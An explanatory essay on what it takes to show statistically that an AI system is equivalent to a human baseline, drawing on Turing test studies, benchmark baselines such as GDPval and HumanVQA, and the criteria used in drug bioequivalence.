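# What it would mean to show that an AI system is equivalent to a human baseline

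## What a claim of equivalence says

Researchers often compare an AI system with people by giving both the same scans, exam questions or essays, scoring the results, and reporting that the system does worse than, better than, or "on par with" the humans. The human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on those tasks under stated conditions, such as the average accuracy of twelve radiologists who read 300 scans without a time limit.

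"On par" is the hardest of these reports to support, though it sounds the most modest. It means there is no difference, and researchers mostly use statistical tests to find differences. No finite sample can show that two quantities are exactly equal. At best, it can show that they differ by less than some amount that makes no practical difference, which statisticians call the equivalence margin. Showing that an AI system is equivalent to a human baseline therefore means showing that the difference between them, in either direction, is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Medicine has long experience with this problem, because drug regulators must decide whether a generic tablet may replace the original, and clinical laboratories must decide whether a new instrument may replace an old one.

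### Three hypotheses and one interval

Let θ be the AI's performance minus the human baseline, say in percentage points of accuracy, so a positive θ means the AI is better. Let Δ be the margin. Every statistical test has a null hypothesis, which the researcher tries to rule out, and an alternative hypothesis, which the researcher may assert after ruling out the null. People often confuse three claims about θ that differ in what the researcher has to rule out.

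| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superiority: the AI is better | θ ≤ 0 | θ > 0 |
| Non-inferiority: the AI is not worse by more than the margin | θ ≤ −Δ | θ > −Δ |
| Equivalence: the AI is neither worse nor better by more than the margin | θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ | −Δ < θ < Δ |

Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe the equivalence test as a reversal of the usual test. In an ordinary test the researcher assumes there is no difference until there is evidence of one, whereas in an equivalence test the researcher assumes there is a difference large enough to matter until there is evidence against it. A researcher with little data therefore cannot claim equivalence. The reversal is easy to forget. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020), a draft report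 for the body that advises England's health service on treatments, defines the claims correctly, but one later sentence gives the null hypothesis of a non-inferiority trial as the new treatment being *not* inferior, which is what such a trial sets out to show.

A single confidence interval can assess all three claims. The interval is a range of values for θ that are compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true θ. The AI is superior if the whole interval lies above zero, non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −Δ, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Here are six invented results with a margin of 5 points. "No" means that the data do not support the claim, which is weaker than showing that it is false.

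| 95% interval for θ | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to +3 | no | yes | yes |
| +1 to +4 | yes | yes | yes |
| −4 to −1 | no (significantly worse) | yes | yes |
| −3 to +9 | no | yes | no |
| +2 to +9 | yes | yes | no |
| −12 to +8 | no | no | no |

The results from +1 to +4 and from −4 to −1 both differ significantly from zero and are both equivalent, which tends to surprise people. These findings are compatible because "significant" only means that the difference is probably not zero, and "equivalent" means that it is probably too small to matter. Mahon and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a treatment can be statistically inferior to the existing one by a clinically unimportant amount. This outcome is likely on large AI benchmarks. If humans get 90% of 50,000 items right and a model gets 89.5%, the 95% interval for θ runs from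 about −0.9 to −0.1. The model is significantly worse, but on most tasks the difference would be too small to matter.

The confidence level for the interval is a matter of convention. Campbell and Gustafson use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level (the standard procedure, explained in a later section). Mahon and colleagues report that the European drug regulator asks for a 95% interval, which is stricter. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, compared two AI systems that adjust a loudspeaker's sound on request, a small specialised model and the larger GPT-4o mini. Eleven listeners scored both systems on 30 requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.095). Because this does not prove equivalence,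 the researchers also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval ran from +0.002 to +0.229, inside the margin, and they concluded that the systems are equivalent. But that interval also lies wholly above zero, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would find the small model better. The 95% interval ran from −0.020 to +0.250, with its upper end right on the margin, so by the stricter standard the systems are not quite equivalent. The conclusion therefore depends on which test the researchers had committed to.

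Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results. Otherwise, as Campbell and Gustafson point out, they can always pick one wide enough to find equivalence, such as a margin of 0.51 for a 90% interval from −0.2 to +0.5.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In the invented results above, the intervals −2 to +3, −3 to +9 and −12 to +8 all contain zero, so a paper could report each as "no significant difference from human experts". The narrowest interval supports equivalence, but the widest is compatible with an AI that is 12 points worse.

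A small study will usually produce a wide interval. Suppose that, in the long run, judges would prefer an AI's essays to human ones only 40% of the time. With 30 comparisons, the result differs significantly from 50%, at the usual 5% level, only if the AI wins nine or fewer (or 21 or more). That happens in about 18% of such studies. The other 82% find no significant difference, even though the judges do prefer the human essays. With 300 comparisons, more than 90% of studies would detect the preference. So if researchers can treat non-significance as parity, those who hope to report parity have an incentive to collect less data.

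Testing for equivalence removes the reward for collecting little data, because a small sample gives an interval too wide to fit inside the margin. Careless measurement can still help the claim. If raters are inattentive or labels are wrong, good and bad performers score more alike, and the estimated difference shrinks toward zero however many cases the researcher collects. Mahon and colleagues cite international guidelines warning that flaws in a trial usually work against a claim of superiority but tend to favour a claim of equivalence. A convincing study therefore also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference if there is one.

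### The Turing test results

A careful and widely reported study of the Turing test illustrates these problems. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party test with five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time when the models were instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), gives the same two figures and covers 1,023 games with 284 participants across all the systems tested.

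Their criterion for passing was that interrogators do no better than the 50% expected by chance. They acknowledge that this amounts to confirming a null result, and that a machine could reach 50% because interrogators were guessing. To test for guessing, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games, so they were not just guessing. This is a useful check of assay sensitivity, but it shows only that interrogators notice a machine as crude as ELIZA, not that the design could detect a model that falls a few points short of people. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, instead take the ELIZA figure as a sign that something is wrong with the test conditions, since about a quarter of verdicts favoured a 1960s chatbot. They added a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for correct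 verdicts in their own three-party test, and found that a model that passed a simple two-minute test failed the stricter one.

UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes LLaMa, which participants picked over a person in 56% of games, as "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". That figure pools two groups with different results. Undergraduates picked LLaMa in 49 of 108 games (45%), and participants from the paid online platform Prolific picked it in 90 of 139 (65%). If one treats the games as independent, the 95% intervals run from about 36% to 55% and from about 57% to 73%, so they do not overlap. The online participants significantly preferred the machine to the person, while the undergraduates' verdicts are compatible with a clear preference for the person. The pooled 56% describes neither group, and it looks close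 to parity partly because the two groups differ from 50% in opposite directions.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants from Prolific. Interrogators picked LLaMa in 84 of 151 games, again 56%, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.17). The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 64%. In a three-party game one witness's win is the other's loss, so the gap between machine and human is twice the distance from 50%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a preference for the human of 5 percentage points to a preference for the machine of 27. Even with a generous margin of 10 points around 50%, LLaMa would not have shown equivalence in any of the three samples.

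GPT-4.5's result fails to show equivalence for a simpler reason, which is that its interval of roughly 67% to 78% is well above 50%. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games, so they could tell the two apart but mislabeled them, and they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. The result shows that GPT-4.5 was superior to humans at being taken for human. GPT-4.5 was no longer available by the time of the longer experiment, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead, and interrogators picked it in 59% of games, marginally more often than chance.

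### When better should count as a failure

People disagree about whether superiority of this kind passes the Turing test, because they disagree about whether the claim should have an upper limit. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test*, distinguishes an absolute criterion from a relative one. A machine meets the absolute criterion if interrogators mistake it for a human at least as often as they correctly recognise the human. The relative criterion measures how close the machine's result is to the human's. GPT-4.5 easily meets the absolute criterion, with 73% against 27%, but the 46-point gap means it does badly on the relative one. With undergraduates, LLaMa does well on the relative criterion but fails the absolute one, as it falls 9 points short of the people.

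Rahimov and colleagues hold that a machine should never "outperform" people at seeming human, so 50% is the best possible score and anything higher points to a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen concede that a significant difference in the machine's favour might count as a failure of indistinguishability. But they reply that interrogators would probably find one of any two real people more human than the other, and a machine might resemble the more convincing one. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one that the machine falls within the range of individual humans. Supporting that claim requires knowing how widely individual humans vary, which cannot be learned from an average score of 73%.

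When an AI takes over human work, whether equivalence requires a limit on how far it can exceed the human baseline depends on how the result is used. Sometimes that limit is essential. Doctors treat a patient when a measurement crosses a cut-off, and the cut-off usually comes from studies in which humans took the measurements. An AI that detects fainter signs of disease may be more accurate, but it will still push patients over a cut-off set for less sensitive readers. A series of measurements raises a similar problem. If a human measured a tumour in January and a more accurate AI measures it in June, part of the measured change comes from switching readers. In these cases a more accurate reader can do harm just as a less accurate one can, and a drug that reaches the blood in larger amounts than the original is likewise not an improvement.

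An AI that stands in for human opinion also needs an upper limit on agreement. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) study language models that replace human annotators, the people who label data for research or training. In most projects, the researcher wants one good label per item, based on the signal that the annotators share. A model that brings the panel into closer agreement than another human would is then desirable, and an equivalence test would wrongly reject it. In other projects, researchers study the disagreement itself, for example when different groups of people find different remarks offensive. A model that makes the labels more uniform would hide that disagreement, so Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided variant of their test for this purpose.

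When a task has right answers and more of them is simply better, the upper limit serves no purpose. There is no reason to reject a program because it finds more real errors in a contract than lawyers do. The appropriate claim is non-inferiority, or superiority if the data allow it. Calling such a result "equivalence" understates how good the system is or, more often, makes a one-sided finding sound stronger than it is. Some tasks are of both kinds. Finding cancers has right answers, but doctors also use the findings to apply rules that came from human readings. A researcher has to decide which use the claim covers before choosing the hypotheses.

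### Equivalent in what

A claim of equivalence also has to name the quantity compared. In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to a single partner and said whether it was a human or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real humans to be human in 67%. GPT-4's result looks like parity when compared with a coin toss, but it is 13 points below the human baseline.

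Even in the three-party version, the result depends on the kind of judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked software to pick out the human. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. The language model GPT-5.5 was right in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%. Where the machine had played the slang-using young person, human accuracy fell to 40% and GPT-5.5's to 58%, while GPTZero's held steady. Some of the software's lead may come from training on text by the models it was judging, as the paper notes, and the interrogators had only minutes in a live chat. Still, the text contained differences that people did not detect, so their failure to tell the conversations apart does not show that the conversations were equivalent.

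Much of the analysis in later sections concerns random error, which an average can conceal. Systematic error, or bias, pushes results in one direction. An AI that reads every tumour as 2 millimetres too large has a bias of +2 millimetres. Random error scatters results around the right value. If an AI overshoots by 4 millimetres on half the tumours and undershoots by 4 on the rest, it has no bias, and a comparison of average readings would find it equivalent to a perfect reader even though every patient would get a wrong measurement. More cases give a more precise estimate of bias but do not reduce it, whereas random error tends to cancel in an average over many patients.

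Measuring error requires a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct when scoring both the AI and the humans. In the Turing test this answer is certain, because the experimenters know who the human was. In medicine, law or essay grading it is often the majority opinion of other experts, who can all make the same mistake. If an AI has learned that mistake from them, its answer is marked correct. Omar and colleagues, who simulated a bias shared by humans and a model, call this a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

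## Measuring the human baseline

The difference θ has two terms, the AI's performance and the human baseline, and both are measured. The human baseline depends on who took the test, how many there were, how much they were paid, and what tools, time and instructions they had. It also depends on how the researcher combines their scores into one number.

Suppose ten doctors each read the same 1,000 chest scans. Six are general radiologists, who get 62, 74, 80, 83, 84 and 85% of the scans right. Four are chest specialists, who get 86, 87, 88 and 91%. The specialists then reread the scans as a panel and get 93%. An AI gets 82% on the same scans.

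| What "human level" means | Human score | The AI's 82% is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the six generalists | 78% | above |
| Mean of all ten doctors | 82% | equal |
| Median of all ten doctors | 84.5% | below |
| Mean of the four specialists | 88% | below |
| Best single doctor | 91% | below |
| Specialists as a panel | 93% | below |

Each row is a legitimate baseline for some purpose, but the AI matches only the mean of all ten doctors, and it outscores just three of them. That mean depends as much on which doctors were recruited as on their skill. It would be 84% if the panel had four generalists and six specialists, with each group's average unchanged. Dropping the one generalist who scored 62% would also raise it to 84%.

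### Time, tools and pay

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks for AI models that process images and text. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only after it. Their average accuracy ranged from 66.9%, when they glimpsed the image and then saw the question, to 81.0%, when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people's accuracy in the first condition and only 6 beat it in the second.

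Published baselines can be even further off. V\*, a benchmark that tests perception of small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants never averaged more than 60.6% on it, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures come from different question formats and different samples of the benchmark, and some targets may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen without zooming. The researchers recommend unlimited viewing with the question shown first as the standard condition, because it is closest to how models are tested, but they warn against treating it as the upper limit of human ability.

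Readers could rarely work any of this out from the original papers. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one team reported a time limit for its participants, and only one reported the screen resolution.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether language models' confidence in their answers is justified, compared 15 models with one volunteer. The volunteer answered 200 questions in one session, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer used the same answer format as the models, so the scores are comparable in form. But a minute is little time to look anything up, and a second volunteer might have done much better or worse.

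Pay affects how hard participants try. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that participants in human tests for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, got $5 per task plus a show-up fee of $115 to $150. Its writer could not tell which set of puzzles the published human average of 60% covers.

The AI's score also depends on the test conditions. On the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). In the second run, it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this effectively human-level performance. But a typical participant would beat the median on about half the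 levels, so 96% is far above human level on this measure.

### What researchers should report

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory to build a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines across AI evaluation. They condensed it into a checklist, which they used to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that current methods are "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to measure differences between people and AI robustly, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

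*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting rules for the benchmarks that AI companies use to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under these rules, a developer who uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, and how they were recruited, including anything likely to bias the sample. The developer should also report their scores with a measure of uncertainty, the time limit, tools and incentives they were given, how long they spent on a typical question, and any difference between the human test and the AI's, such as a shortened set of questions. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a danger threshold agreed on by a panel of experts.

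McCaslin and colleagues cite the review by Wei and colleagues for several statistical points. Small samples are a common fault in machine learning and make human baselines noisy. Researchers should therefore use a power calculation to work out how many people they need for a study to be likely to detect a difference of a given size. The human score also needs its own uncertainty measure, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an apparent difference is due to chance. The same is true of an apparent similarity, which is the case that matters for equivalence.

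Developers do not yet follow these rules closely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Some researchers leave out the human baseline on purpose. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems that build financial spreadsheets, explains that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, their time limit and whether anyone reviews their work before grading, and that none of these has a standard setting. It grades the systems against what the work requires and estimates how long a person would need for each task. That choice is defensible, and the paper gives the explanation that McCaslin and colleagues ask for, but without a human score it can't support a claim of equivalence.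 A researcher who wants to claim equivalence has to choose a setting for each of these conditions and report it.

### Experts or everyone

McCaslin and colleagues think that experts will often be the most informative baseline for tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills, because people tend to treat expert performance as the standard for high competence. They add that "expert" is a loose term that could include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat in question.

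*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes a much broader group. It would test AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare them with a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US). People and systems would get the same instructions, response format and tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. A stronger test would require the system to match the best person, but the researchers note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

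These proposals suit different questions. Most adults cannot read a chest scan, so a representative sample of them would be a useless baseline for a radiology AI. Comparing a system with fifteen virologists, on the other hand, would give little evidence of whether it has the general abilities of a person. A result against one group can mislead when it is used to support a claim about the other, because a system could beat 95% of adults on legal questions and still do worse than every practising lawyer.

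Percentiles preserve information that an average hides. In the example of the ten doctors, the AI that equals the mean is only at the 30th percentile. Percentiles are awkward for setting a margin, though, because when people's scores lie close together, a difference too small to matter can move a system from the 30th percentile to the 70th.

### People are a sample too

The scans in a study are a sample of all the scans doctors might read, and the doctors are a sample of all those who might have taken part. Whether the analysis should account for the sampling of doctors depends on the claim, and accounting for it can change whether the system is judged equivalent.

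Suppose the AI scores 82%, the ten doctors average 82%, and the margin is 5 points. The estimate of θ is then zero. Suppose first that the researcher treats the doctors as fixed. The claim is then about these ten people, and the only uncertainty is how they and the AI would do on other scans. If the estimate's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is 1.2 points with 1,000 scans, the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +2.4 points. This is within the margin, so the AI's accuracy is equivalent to the average of these ten doctors.

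Now suppose the researcher treats the doctors as random, meaning a sample of such doctors in general. Ten others would have had a different mean. The scores of these ten have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so their mean has a standard error of 8.4/√10, or about 2.7. The two errors combine as √(1.2² + 2.7²), which is about 2.9. With so few doctors, the researcher has to multiply this by about 2.2 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from about −6 to +6. The same data no longer support equivalence, or even non-inferiority.

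Reading more scans would hardly help. Ten times as many scans would shrink the first interval to less than a point on either side, but the second would stay at about 6 points, because most of its width comes from differences among doctors. Forty doctors with the same spread would narrow it to about 3.5 points.

A hospital considering replacing its own ten readers can reasonably treat them as fixed, but a study that makes a claim about "radiologists" has to treat them as a sample. Even then, the calculation assumes that the participants resemble a random draw from the group, which volunteers and online panels may not. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, undergraduates and paid online participants gave clearly different verdicts on the same model. A study with a single volunteer, such as *ConfidenceBench*, cannot estimate how much people differ, and its comparison holds only for that volunteer.

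A well-documented baseline can still have too few participants to be precise. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a well-reported baseline in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the width of that interval reflects the spread among experts, a study with a 5-point equivalence margin would need about 150 experts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the AI were exactly as good as the average expert.

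Researchers with a limited budget have to divide it between raters and items. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports experiments in which about 1,000 labels were often enough for reliable results, but only when they were divided in the right way. Many items with a few raters each worked best for scoring a model against the majority opinion, while capturing the full spread of human answers took fewer items with far more raters for each.

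### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI and professional work, involves most of these choices. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals built the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. They needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one without labels, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

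The human baseline here is one experienced professional, whom OpenAI selected partly for a strong résumé, doing a task they wrote themselves. The task's author knows best what the request means, so this baseline is probably harder to match than a random member of the profession would be. The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

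The headline figure is "wins plus ties", the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's product as good as or better than the human's. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

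This scale counts every tie in the AI's favor, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that the AI equals the professionals. A model that wins 50 of 100 comparisons and loses 50 scores 50%, but so does a model that wins 10, ties 40 and loses 50, even though graders prefer the human's work five times as often as the second model's. Two equally skilled professionals compared in the same way would each score above 50% if there were any ties. Graders favor neither side when wins equal losses, which is the same as wins plus half the ties making up 50% of comparisons.

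Even if graders preferred the model's work exactly as often as the human's, that would not establish equivalence, because a preference records which product is better and not by how much. A model could reach parity by being slightly better on half the tasks and dangerously wrong on the other half. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look at the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker, and in about 29% of ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic. In 23% they thought the model's work was better.

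Disagreement of this sort also pulls scores toward 50%, which makes a model look closer to parity than it is. Human graders agreed with each other in 71% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, this rate is consistent with each grader picking the product that was actually better about 82% of the time. A model whose work was worse on 70% of tasks would then win about 37% of comparisons instead of 30%.

The interval around a score again depends on what counts as the sample. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would run from about 45% to just under 50%. But each task has nine comparisons. If those nine always gave the same result, there would be only 220 independent results, and the interval would run from 41% to 54%. The correct width is somewhere between these two, and GDPval has no equivalence margin to compare the interval with.

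Results like these depend on the judges as much as on the workers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people had judged long pieces of AI-written text, and used a language model to help analyse more than 1,800 others. They found that researchers often fail to report who the judges were or how to interpret their judgments. Other researchers use an AI as the judge. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, a Gemini model decides wins and ties on GDPval tasks. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). That looks the same as the agreement between human graders, but with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%.

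Graders rated the best models' work as good as or better than the professional's in about 85% of comparisons, so equivalence is no longer the natural claim for these models. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw that stronger models might one day replace the human baseline. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores its own version of GDPval with Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. These ratings show how far apart the models are, but they don't measure the models' distance from professionals unless the professionals' work is also in the competition. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

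### Thresholds that compare a model with an employee

Some of the most consequential human comparisons appear in AI companies' policies. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by EconoTimes, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires superiority to humans but doesn't specify the baseline. The humans could be the representative adults that Burnell and colleagues propose or professionals with 14 years' experience, and "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages.

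Safety thresholds can be almost as loosely defined. McCaslin and colleagues observed in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a system able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. Testing a model against that threshold would require junior researchers to do a fair share of the real job over weeks or months, and the sample would have to be large enough to show how much they differ. The test's designers would also have to decide which tools the juniors may use. OpenAI reports that more than 85% of the company uses its coding agent, Codex, every week, so a baseline of juniors without AI would describe a job that hardly exists there any more. If the juniors could use AI, the test would compare a model working alone with a person using a model. That comparison is more useful if the worry is that AI research could continue without people, because it measures what the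 person still adds.

To show that its model is below the threshold, a company has to show that the model is worse than the juniors by more than some margin Δ, so the whole interval for θ must lie below −Δ. Testing the model against five juniors and finding no proof that it matches them would not be enough. The choice of baseline also affects how dangerous the model looks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce a baseline that is too low and make a model seem riskier than it is. A company could make the opposite error by comparing its model with its best researchers, which would make the model seem safer than a comparison with juniors would.

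## Equal on average, equal in spread, equal case by case

A researcher who has settled on a human baseline still has to decide which features of the results should match. Suppose people's work on some task scores 70 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI scores 75 nine times in ten and 25 once in ten. The AI's mean is also 70 (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25). But if the human scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of them fall below 50, compared with 10% of the AI's.

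A comparison of means would miss this. With 200 pieces of work from each side and a margin of 5 points, well over nine in ten studies would find the AI equivalent to people. That conclusion may be right for a company that needs thousands of photographs tagged and judges the collection as a whole, but it is wrong for someone who has to rely on a single piece of work.

Pharmacologists faced the same problem with generic drugs and distinguished three kinds of equivalence. Average equivalence means that the two drugs' mean results match. Population equivalence means that the distributions of results match in both mean and spread. Individual equivalence means that the two drugs give matching results in the same person.

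### How a bioequivalence study works

A generic drug contains the same amount of the same active ingredient as the original, but its effect may still differ. Public concern about this began in the early 1970s with poisonings from the heart drug digoxin (Schall and Endrenyi, *Bioequivalence*, 2010). A British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of digoxin that its tablets delivered to the blood. Regulators therefore compare blood levels as well as ingredients.

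*Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* (Tóthfalusi, Endrényi and Chow, 2014) describes the usual study, in which between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original. Half take the generic first and half take the original first, with enough time between doses for the drug to leave the body. Researchers draw several blood samples after each dose and calculate total exposure over time and peak concentration. Because each volunteer takes both products, differences between people in how fast they break down the drug largely cancel out.

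The researchers then take logarithms to compare the products by their ratio, and calculate a 90% interval for the ratio of the two averages. The generic passes if the interval lies between 80% and 125% (a later section explains these limits). Statisticians call this average bioequivalence.

The test doesn't limit how much the generic's results can vary. An erratic product produces a wider interval, but it can still pass if its manufacturer tests enough volunteers. Tóthfalusi and colleagues point out that a generic of uneven quality could overdose a patient on some days and underdose them on others. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites a study of cyclosporine, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. The generic passed on average, but 18% of the individual ratios of generic to original were below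 80% for total exposure, as were 38% for peak concentration. Some of those low ratios probably weren't caused by the generic, because a person's blood level also varies between two doses of the same product.

### Starting a drug and switching to it

In 1990 the biostatisticians Anderson and Hauck asked whether equivalence on average was enough for individual patients. They distinguished two situations, which Tóthfalusi and colleagues describe.

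Two products are *prescribable* if a patient who has never taken the drug can start on either one. The doctor doesn't know what blood level this patient will reach on either product, so population bioequivalence requires only that the two produce the same range of levels across patients.

Two drug products are *switchable* if a patient who already takes one, perhaps at a dose that the doctor has adjusted over months, can change to the other. A matching range across patients is not enough for this, because the new product has to produce the same level in that particular patient. Individual bioequivalence addresses this requirement. Tóthfalusi and colleagues give an extreme example: the people with the highest levels on the generic could have the lowest levels on the original, and vice versa. The two products would then have the same mean and spread, but a patient who switched could still go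 from too much drug to too little.

US law makes a similar distinction for biological drugs, which come from living organisms and can only be approximated by competitors. Under a 2009 act, a "biosimilar" must be highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences. An "interchangeable" product must also be expected to give the same clinical result in any given patient, and alternating between it and the original must carry no more risk than staying on the original.

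### The FDA's criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned these ideas into formulas in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001). The general idea is to compare the difference between a result on the generic drug and a result on the original with the difference between two results on the original, which is rarely zero. The generic is acceptable if the first difference is not much greater than the second.

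Let m be the difference between the two products' average levels on the logarithmic scale. Let V be the total variance of a product's results across people and occasions, and W the variance within one person from one dose to the next. T marks the generic (the "test" product) and R the original (the "reference").

For population bioequivalence, the two results come from different people. If one person takes the generic and another the original, the expected squared difference between them is m² + V_T + V_R. If both take the original, it is 2V_R. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by V_R gives the criterion:

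(m² + V_T − V_R) / V_R ≤ a fixed limit

For individual bioequivalence, both results come from the same person. The expected squared difference between the generic and the original is then m² + D + W_T + W_R, and between two doses of the original it is 2W_R. The criterion is:

(m² + D + W_T − W_R) / W_R ≤ a fixed limit

D is the subject-by-product interaction, the amount by which the difference between the products varies from person to person. It depends on the spread of people's average levels on each product (S_T and S_R, as standard deviations) and on the correlation ρ between a person's average level on one product and on the other:

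D = (S_T − S_R)² + 2(1 − ρ) × S_T × S_R

D is zero only if people vary equally on the two products and the correlation is perfect. The FDA estimated that if the square root of D is about 0.136, roughly 10% of people have a personal ratio of generic to original below 80% or above 125%, even when the two products have the same average.

Dividing by the original's variance scales the comparison to the variation patients already experience. A 10% difference between products matters less if the original's own level changes by 30% from dose to dose. But for a drug whose level varies very little, this division would make trivial differences look large, so the FDA set a minimum for the divisor. In the individual criterion, the minimum was 0.04, which corresponds to variation of about 20% from dose to dose.

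The FDA derived the limit for the individual criterion from ln 1.25, the largest difference in averages that the ordinary test allows. It squared that figure, added 0.03 for the interaction and 0.02 for the difference in within-person variance, and divided the total by 0.04. The result is 2.4948, the limit used in *Sample Size Determination for Individual Bioequivalence Inference*. When the criterion divides by the original drug's own variance, a generic exactly at the limit would typically differ from the original, in the same person, by about 1.5 times as much as two doses of the original differ from each other.

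A study that gives each volunteer each product once can't separate D from ordinary variation between doses. The FDA therefore recommended a four-period study, in which half the volunteers take generic, original, generic, original, and the rest alternate starting with the original.

### Why the terms can offset each other

Each criterion adds its terms before comparing the total with the limit. The variance terms are differences, so they can be negative. A generic that is less variable than the original can therefore pass with a larger difference in means.

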